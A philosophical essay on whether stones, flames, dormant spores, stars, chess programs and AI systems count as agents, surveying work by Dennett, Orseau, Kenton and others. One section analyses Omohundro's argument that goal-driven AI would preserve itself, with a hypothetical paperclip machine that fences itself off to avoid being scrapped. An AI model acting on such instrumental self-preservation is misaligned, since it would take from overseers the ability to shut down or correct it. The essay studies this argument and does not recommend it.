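Martinez-Saito (2025), in *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter*, proposes a much simpler score called "lifeness", which is an entity's lifespan multiplied by the amount of information needed to describe it. An elementary particle scores zero because it has no parts to describe. Martinez-Saito calls long-lived but simple things such as stones "non-autonomous persistent entities", as opposed to autonomous ones such as green algae and ecosystems.

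This formula doesn't exclude rocks. An *E. coli* cell with 46 million bits, from the estimate above, and an assumed life of one hour scores 46 million bit-hours. A stone that takes only one bit to describe but lasts a billion years scores nearly 9 trillion, about 190,000 times as much. The bacterium does better if we count its whole lineage, which has also lasted for billions of years, but then the result depends on whether we score individuals or kinds.

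The filter is a program that looks for entities among moving particles. It groups the particles into clusters, and clusters of clusters, and tends to keep a grouping that improves the balance between accuracy and simplicity. It is "lazy" because it tries only a few random changes at each step. Martinez-Saito ran 41 simulated worlds and found preliminary signs that lifeness depends on the range of the forces between particles.

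Martinez-Saito expects the filter to work poorly on a static, solid-like lattice, finding only one or two levels of clusters. That would lower a crystal's score but wouldn't exclude it, since a long enough lifespan can make up for low complexity. The filter also doesn't detect whether an entity needs a supply of energy. In the simulated worlds, one particle can chase another that moves away from it, and the rules keep supplying the energy for this. Two particles that attract each other can settle and stay together without that supply. The filter fits clusters to positions and ignores velocities, so either pair could count as a lasting entity.

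### Dried animals and dormant spores

Some things change how they last over time, and others last without a supply but need one to recover. The table shows the probable results of the two tests. These are inferences from how each thing works, not reported results.

| Thing | If its supply stops | If someone scrambles its match with its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Dried tardigrade | It keeps its structure for years | No loss while it stays dry |
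| Bacterial spore | It keeps its structure for years | No loss until nutrients might arrive |
| Intact autogen | It keeps its structure | No loss in the basic version |
| Crystal in solution | It keeps its shape but can't regrow a corner | No loss among identical solutions |
| Isolated star | It changes over millions of years | No loss |

Many tardigrades, which are tiny animals, can survive drying out. As they dry, they curl up, lose nearly all their water and stop moving and feeding. In 1959 the biologist David Keilin introduced the term *cryptobiosis*, or hidden life, for a state in which an organism shows no visible signs of life and its metabolism is barely measurable or has reversibly stopped. In a 2001 review, James Clegg suggested that organisms in this state are neither living in the usual sense nor dead.

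Extreme cold provides a severe version of the cut-off test. In 1950 Paul Becquerel cooled dried tardigrades to within a tenth of a degree of absolute zero, and some revived afterwards. At that temperature, even an energy barrier of 0.01 eV is more than 1,000 times *kT*, so ordinary chemistry stops, and the animals' structure must have lasted in the same way as a rock's. An active tardigrade needs oxygen and food to keep itself going, so the same animal can last in either way, as the pig enzyme did at 25 and 37 °C. A dried tardigrade at ordinary temperatures doesn't last forever, because its DNA slowly accumulates damage that it can't repair until it gets wet again.

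Bacterial spores can last even longer, staying dormant for thousands of years according to UC San Diego. A spore is a partly dehydrated cell in a protective coat, and biologists have generally thought that it does nothing until it germinates. But Kikuchi, Galera-Laporta and colleagues (2022) found in *Electrochemical potential enables dormant spores to integrate environmental signals* that a dormant spore can keep a kind of count of brief exposures to nutrients.

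Researchers gave thousands of *Bacillus subtilis* spores a three-minute pulse of L-alanine, a nutrient that triggers germination. Only about 5% germinated. Two hours later they gave the rest an identical pulse, and about half of those germinated. The first pulse had therefore changed the spores that stayed dormant.

Kikuchi and colleagues propose an explanation based on potassium. A cell accumulates potassium ions while it is turning into a spore. Nutrients open channels in the spore's membrane, and some of the potassium flows out, which takes no new energy because its concentration is higher inside. The channels close when the nutrients are gone. Once the potassium falls below a certain level, the spore germinates.

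Several experiments support this. Spores without an important potassium importer started with less potassium, and 42% of them germinated after one pulse. Spores without one of the potassium channels also started with less, and 30% germinated after one pulse, but the first pulse did little to increase their response to the next. When Kikuchi and colleagues blocked the channels of normal spores with quinine, about 80% stayed dormant after the second pulse, compared with about 45% without the drug. A strong potassium solution around the spores almost abolished the effect of the first pulse, but an equally concentrated solution of sorbitol, a sugar alcohol, did not.

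A dormant spore responds to its surroundings by using up a store that it filled beforehand. Stopping its supply makes no difference, because it has none. Scrambling the signals it receives would make a difference if the time span included a chance to germinate. Suppose half the spores are in places that are about to become rich in food, and only those spores germinate. The later population is half growing and half dormant, with an entropy of 1 bit. If the signals were scrambled, half the spores would still germinate, but half of those would be in barren places and starve. With 1,024 equally likely dead states, the entropy would be 4 bits, so the signals lower it by 3 bits.

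The desert salt has the same value, but its match with its surroundings existed from the start, while the spores have to detect the nutrients. Over a week in which no nutrients could arrive, the value of the spores' information would be zero.

### Autogens and crystals

Deacon's hypothetical autogen is also inert for part of its existence. It contains two kinds of molecule, each of which speeds up the other's formation. One of the reactions has a by-product that assembles into a shell, much as some virus coats do. The shell traps the catalysts, and the reactions stop when the ingredients inside run out. If something breaks the shell where more ingredients are available, the reactions start again and make material for a new one.

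An intact autogen therefore lasts without a supply in the cut-off test, as a rock does. But if one breaks the shell first and provides no ingredients, the catalysts drift apart and the autogen is gone, so it needs a supply to recover.

In the basic version, the shell breaks at random, so an autogen has no information to scramble. Deacon has also imagined shells that weaken when ingredients stick to them. Autogens with these shells would tend to open where they could rebuild themselves, and scrambling that information would harm them, as it would harm spores.

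Even a crystal needs a supply of material to recover from damage. In the 1850s, Louis Pasteur described how a broken crystal, put back in the solution it grew in, fills in the damaged part and regains its regular shape. On a dry shelf, the broken crystal would keep its shape but couldn't repair it. If the solution contains more dissolved material than it can hold at equilibrium, free energy falls as the material joins the crystal, so the repair runs downhill, like a ball rolling into a valley.

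But the crystal keeps growing past its old size until the surplus in the solution runs out, so it recovers only its shape. It also adds only molecules that are already in the solution, whereas the autogen makes the catalysts and shell material that repair it. This makes the autogen more like the bacterium, although the autogen, like the crystal, can last without a supply.

### A star that corrects itself

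The Sun is not in thermodynamic equilibrium, though it looks like a system at equilibrium because its gravity and internal pressure balance. Its core is at about 15 million kelvin and its surface at about 5,800, and fusion replaces the energy it continually radiates into space.

The Sun also corrects its own rate of fusion. Its main fusion process speeds up roughly as the fourth power of temperature, so a core 1% hotter would release about 4% more energy. The extra energy makes the core expand, which cools it and slows the fusion. In a simple model of a star as a ball of ideal gas, adding one unit of energy lowers the heat in the gas by one unit, because lifting the gas against gravity takes two units.

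By the strict definition, the Sun maintains itself, much as a candle flame does, because its present configuration depends on fusion, and its own gravity and heat keep fusion going. But the cut-off test could miss this dependence if it ended too soon. If the Sun's pressure vanished, it would collapse in about half an hour, but if only its fusion stopped, it would shrink slowly and could go on shining for roughly 30 million years on the energy released by the shrinking. An experimenter who waited only a million years might conclude that the Sun didn't need fusion.

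A star like the Sun ends as a white dwarf. Quantum mechanics limits how tightly electrons can pack together, and the resulting pressure would hold the white dwarf up even at absolute zero. The Sun will then last without burning fuel, more like a rock than a flame.

The Sun nearly meets the definition of regulation used so far, because it changes its activity in response to conditions and keeps its temperature within limits. But it fails Powers's tests, because it has no sensor that an experimenter could cover and no reference that could change while the rest stayed the same. It also has no alternative to fusion that it could switch to. It fails the scrambling test too, because an isolated star would burn the same way in another empty region of space.

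### Is agency an activity or a capacity?

If a system has agency only while it is acting, a tardigrade stops being an agent when it dries out and becomes one again when it gets wet. This view is consistent, and it suits definitions that require a network of processes that keep one another going, such as the 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, because no such network is running in a dried tardigrade. A spore differs slightly because something happens inside it when nutrients arrive.

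The alternative is that agency is a capacity. Aristotle distinguished having knowledge from using it, since a sleeping geometer still knows geometry. In the same way, a dried tardigrade could have the ability to feed and move without using it. This fits how people usually talk, since they say that the tardigrade survived the drought, not that a new one replaced it.

The capacity must be limited, however, or too many things will have it. An unlit candle can become a flame, and a bag of suitable chemicals could in principle become a cell. One reasonable limit is that the system must already have working parts for regulating itself and need only the right conditions to start using them. A dried tardigrade can meet this condition because it still has its nerves and muscles, but an unlit candle has no such parts. On this view, a dried tardigrade gradually loses its agency as it accumulates damage,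 and we may be unable to tell how much it has left without rehydrating it.

Dormancy also weakens Nave's contrast between the electricity control centre, which could restart after a blackout, and a bacterium, which couldn't restart after losing its energy supply. The contrast holds for an active cell, but *B. subtilis* responds to starvation by building a spore that can restart after years without energy. Nave could reply that the bacterium built the spore itself, while engineers built the control centre. The difference would then lie in how each came to be able to last, rather than in how it lasts now.

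## Can something be an agent without maintaining itself?

A chess program can plan several moves ahead, sacrifice a knight to trap the king and change its plan when the opponent does something unexpected, but it does nothing to keep its computer running. If someone reaches for the plug, it keeps searching for the best move until the power goes off. People who watch it play naturally say it is trying to win, but they have no reason to say it is trying to survive. If it is an agent, agency doesn't require self-maintenance.

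A thermostat is a simpler example. University course slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) list it among "Simple (Uninteresting) Agents".

Self-sacrifice is a weaker counterexample than the chess program, which never maintains itself at all. A soldier who throws herself on a grenade to save her friends is certainly acting, but not to preserve her own body. A defender of self-maintenance can accept this, because the 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde requires an agent to help maintain some of its own processes but doesn't require every action to do so. The soldier's body had maintained itself for years, so her sacrifice shows that some actions don't aim at self-preservation, but not that something can act without being self-maintaining.

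Anyone who counts the chess program as an agent needs a definition that excludes the rock without mentioning self-maintenance.

### Predicting a thing from its goals

On the wiki of the AI Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Bloom and Leventov define agency as acting effectively to achieve one's goals. They say that a rock lacks agency because it "has no goals and no ability to act". They add that the more agentic a being is, the better one can predict its actions from its goals. But prediction alone doesn't exclude the rock, because anyone who assumed that it wanted to stay where it was would predict its behaviour almost perfectly.

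Daniel Dennett discussed a similar case in his essay "True Believers" (1981). He imagined describing a lectern as a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. The lectern stays put, just as such a being should. Dennett answered that the description lets us predict nothing we couldn't predict without it. By contrast, we can't in practice work out a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, but we can predict a lot by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

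Dennett called prediction from physical laws the *physical stance*, and prediction from beliefs and desires the *intentional stance*. In his view, a thing has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. This criterion doesn't mention energy or upkeep, and it excludes both rocks and flames because the intentional stance doesn't predict their behaviour in this way.

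One objection is that the result depends on who is predicting. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a human body could predict what people do without attributing beliefs and desires to them. Dennett replied that the Martians would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker who wants to buy shares could telephone, write or send a messenger, even though these actions have little in common physically. A rock shows no such pattern, because it has no second way of staying put if something blocks the first.

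Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal and the assumption that it usually chooses the best action for reaching that goal. An observer starts by treating the two descriptions as equally likely, then calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each. The ratio of these probabilities gives the odds between the two descriptions.

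In their test world, a triangle moved through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while treated as an agent, it headed for one of the balloons. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
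| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The odds depend heavily on which agents the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The odds favoured the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to 1 if the observer considered agents that could change their goals, but favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to 1 if it considered only agents that couldn't.

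Orseau and colleagues exclude a falling stone because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A stone at rest is harder to exclude. Suppose the triangle in their tests could also stay where it was, and "stay here" were added to the list of goals. By the formulas behind most of those tests, 25 steps without moving would favour the agent explanation by about 180 to 1, because the goal predicts stillness from the start, while the device description initially treats all five options as equally likely.

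A method that penalised longer descriptions would probably remove this advantage, because "never move" is an extremely short rule. Orseau and colleagues describe such a method, though no computer could run it exactly. They also accept that their probabilities are subjective and reflect the observer's background knowledge.

### Would it act differently if the world were different?

A rock that happened to be the right size to block a pipe would stop the water as well as any plug, and a record of its behaviour wouldn't show that the fit was accidental. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to criticise the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock wouldn't change if the pipe were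 wider, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, compared with 30% if it tries to go left.

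An experimenter could now make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. The mouse would then do best to aim left, although the cheese is still usually on the right. If it switches after enough trials to notice the change, it was choosing a direction because of where that choice led. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that use many such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

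A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold, even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), because the training process adapts but the trained program usually doesn't.

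Kenton and colleagues' definition conflicts with Dennett's approach. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, contains a network that proposes moves by reacting to the current board. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward this network, even without any search through future moves, because "it wants to win" is a much simpler description than a list of its settings. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the network stops being an agent once training ends.

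Their definition also makes it doubtful that the bacterium is an agent. *E. coli* mutants that can't digest galactose still swim towards it, so an individual cell apparently doesn't change its steering when a chemical stops being useful. Natural selection could change that steering over many generations, so the bacterium together with its evolution would pass the test, as the thermostat does together with its designers. Even a rock can qualify this way. A plumber who chooses a rock to block a pipe would choose a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together adapt, though the rock contributes only its size.

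*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes this approach further from biology. It bases its notion of "functional agency" on Kenton and colleagues' definition and sets conscious experience aside.

In an online discussion of agency, one participant excluded the rock because it learns nothing about its environment. On this view, a learning algorithm is an agent but the fixed behaviour it produces isn't, and evolution is a weak agent. Another participant agreed with the distinction but thought "intelligence" was a better word for it. A philosophical argument for requiring learning is that agency needs control, and that one gains control only by acting on the world and noticing how it responds. This implies that a newborn baby is not yet an agent. It may also mean that some solids count as agents, since a repeatedly sheared material can retain a trace of how far it was sheared.

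### Agents as modellers

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti require much less of an agent. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting incoming information into categories is enough for a minimal model. More complex agents have feedback between their models, or use them to imagine situations they have never encountered.

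They want a definition that could help interpret quantum mechanics, where an "observer" need not be alive. They disagree with the physicist Carlo Rovelli, whose notion of agency they take to cover every interacting physical system. They think an agent needs internal structure and that storing information isn't enough. But they accept that a single electron could in principle qualify if it sorted its interactions by its position and its spin, a magnetic property. They also hold that whether something is an agent depends on how it is described. An atom could qualify if described as a collection of particles, but not if a theory treats it as a single unit.

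If an electron might be an agent, it is hard to exclude a rock. Water that freezes in a small crack widens it, and the wider crack lets in more water. The crack is a record of past frosts that affects how the rock responds to the next one. Barzegar and colleagues could reply that the rock stores this information without organising or using it. That reply is reasonable, but we can't clearly tell from their definition whether a rock is an agent until they explain what using information involves in a system as simple as an electron.

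### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

Abel and colleagues would expect this dependence on description. They claim that agency is relative to a reference frame, and they defend that claim separately for each of their four conditions.

An agent needs a boundary. For a learning program that contains a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. This choice can change which behaviour counts as best for the agent.

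An agent must also be the source of its own actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, one could say that the wall acts by falling, but the energy comes from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. Abel and colleagues use Kenton and colleagues' method to make this distinction precise, but the method's results depend on which variables the causal model includes. For example, if someone modelled the position of a mouse looking for cheese but left out the cheese, the method would identify reaching a particular position as the mouse's goal.

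The next condition is that an agent has goals. Behaviour alone doesn't determine what those goals are, because a reward function that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. Flint's constant utility function raised the same problem for the rock in a box. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore add a principle, such as a preference for simple reward functions, and different principles can lead them to infer different goals from the same behaviour.

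Finally, an agent adapts. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh observed in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but it always follows the same rule. It adapts if changing its output is enough, but not if the rule must change too.

These arguments show that we must make several choices before deciding whether a system is an agent, but not that all the choices are equally good. An engineer must specify a load before she can say whether a bridge is strong enough, but the answer then depends on the bridge. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, yet they also suggest that explanatory or predictive power could help us choose between frames, in which case some frames are better than others.

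Unlike a rock at equilibrium, a flame depends on fuel and oxygen wherever the system's boundary lies. If the boundary surrounds only the flame, wax vapour and oxygen flow in from outside. If it surrounds a candle in a sealed jar, nothing flows in, but the flame uses up the oxygen already in the jar and then goes out. A piece of granite at equilibrium in the same jar uses nothing up.

The difference also doesn't depend on what counts as a goal or an adaptation, because the cut-off test uses neither idea. Observers only have to agree on which configuration they are asking about and wait long enough.

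The choice of frame matters more when we ask whether the flame or the rock is closer to being an agent. Someone who ties agency to upkeep will put the flame closer to the bacterium, while someone who ties it to successful prediction from goals will group the flame with the rock, because we can explain both with physics and chemistry, without referring to goals.

### Protecting oneself as a means

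A system that doesn't depend on its own upkeep may still have a reason to protect itself. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to preserve themselves, because a destroyed system usually can't achieve its goal. "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary system whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the universe. It would protect itself if it predicted that its destruction would mean fewer paperclips.

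Suppose such a machine can run for 100 days and makes 1,000 paperclips a day. If it does nothing to protect itself, there is a 10% chance that someone will scrap it before it starts, so on average it will make 90,000. Spending the first day building a fence would remove the danger and still leave time to make 99,000, so building the fence would serve its goal better. But if the machine could melt itself down into 200,000 paperclips, destroying itself would serve the same goal better still.

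Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove formal results about resources, not survival. Their model divides the universe into regions, some of which the agent may care about and others not. They show that if the agent can gather resources in a region it is indifferent to, without a permanent loss of resources, doing so won't reduce its success elsewhere and may increase it. Their example is solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. The agent isn't part of any region in the model, so nothing that happens in the regions can destroy it. The argument for self-preservation still rests on Omohundro's informal reasoning.

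Protecting oneself for the sake of another goal is different from existing only through self-maintenance. A thing can do either, both or neither.

| | Lasts only through its own upkeep | Lasts without its own upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Protects itself for another goal | A climber who checks her rope so that she can get home to her children | The paperclip machine |
| Doesn't protect itself for another goal | A candle flame | A rock |

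The flame's survival can't be a means to another goal, because the flame has no other goal. The paperclip machine might protect itself well, but if it stopped and nobody interfered, its metal parts would last much as the rock does. A definition of agency that requires self-preservation therefore has to specify whether it means protecting oneself in order to achieve something else, as the paperclip machine does, or continuing to exist only through one's own activity, as the flame does.

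Some writers on AI argue that a capable enough agent will need to maintain a self in any case. Thinking takes time and energy, so a system in a changing or hostile environment has to decide what is worth thinking about. They argue that it can do this well only if it keeps track of what belongs to it and bears the consequences of its own mistakes. This might be true of an agent that has to cope with almost anything, though even supporters of the argument allow that a program that only plays Go may be an exception. At most, the argument shows that self-maintenance is useful to some agents, not that a system without it can't act.

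### Borrowed goals and borrowed upkeep

The main reply to the chess program example is that people supply both the program's goal and its upkeep. A programmer chose checkmate as the goal, and the owner pays for the electricity and replaces broken parts. Wooldridge and colleagues say that a thermostat has a "delegated goal" of keeping a room at the right temperature. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. One could infer that the people are the real agents, and that the program deserves no more credit for winning than the rock in the pipe does for stopping the water.

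Xabier Barandiaran, who co-wrote the 2009 definition, and Lola Almendros applied this reasoning to large language models in "Transforming Agency" (2024). They argued that a model such as the one behind ChatGPT isn't an individual in the required sense, because its own activity doesn't produce or sustain it, and that it doesn't generate its own norms. They thought it only partly meets the condition of being a source of activity, since it responds when someone prompts it. They compared it to a library that talks, and suggested that people and language models together could still form new kinds of agency.

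Developers have since connected language models to tools and let them run in a loop, so a model can take many steps after one instruction. This weakens the complaint that the model only responds to prompts, but not the other complaints, because the model still doesn't rebuild its hardware or depend on its own success to exist.

Living things also depend on others, which complicates the complaint about borrowed upkeep. A patient on a ventilator can't breathe without a machine, but she can still make decisions. A tapeworm relies on its host to digest its food. A defender of the complaint can answer that both still rebuild their own cells. Moreno and Mossio don't count viruses as agents because, in their view, viruses show agent-like abilities only as parts of larger systems such as cells.

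The strict definition is consistent, but it isn't clear why rebuilding one's body should determine whether one can act. Imagine that surgeons gradually replaced a woman's cells with durable parts that did the same jobs and never needed repair. Even if she went on making plans, keeping promises and changing her mind for good reasons, the definition would imply that at some point she had stopped being an agent. Someone could argue that such a person is impossible, because caring about anything depends on having a body that can fail, but that is a substantial claim about how minds work, and a definition of agency can't establish it.

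People can also act on goals that came from elsewhere. A nurse who gives a patient medicine on a doctor's instructions is acting, even though the doctor chose the treatment. Many of people's goals come from evolution, parents and employers. Bickhard's supporters have a particular reason not to rely on a goal's origin, because they hold that a lion formed by chance would have working kidneys despite having no history. By the same reasoning, a thermostat formed by chance should regulate a room as truly as one from a factory, so a thermostat's history can't disqualify it from being an agent.

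A better objection is that a nurse can question the doctor's instructions, refuse them or notice that the medicine is making the patient worse, while a simple chess program can't do anything similar with its goal of checkmate. But this objection is about the program's inflexibility, and a more sophisticated program might be able to revise its goals without maintaining itself.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, uses "agency" only for a kind of process and defines an agent as a system with a suitable internal architecture. Two machines can have the same architecture even if one repairs itself and a technician repairs the other. If architecture alone made something an agent, either both machines would be agents or neither would.

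Like the thermostat next to a hot lamp, the chess program stays intact however often it fails. We can ignore this when predicting its next move, but not when asking whether losing is bad for the program.
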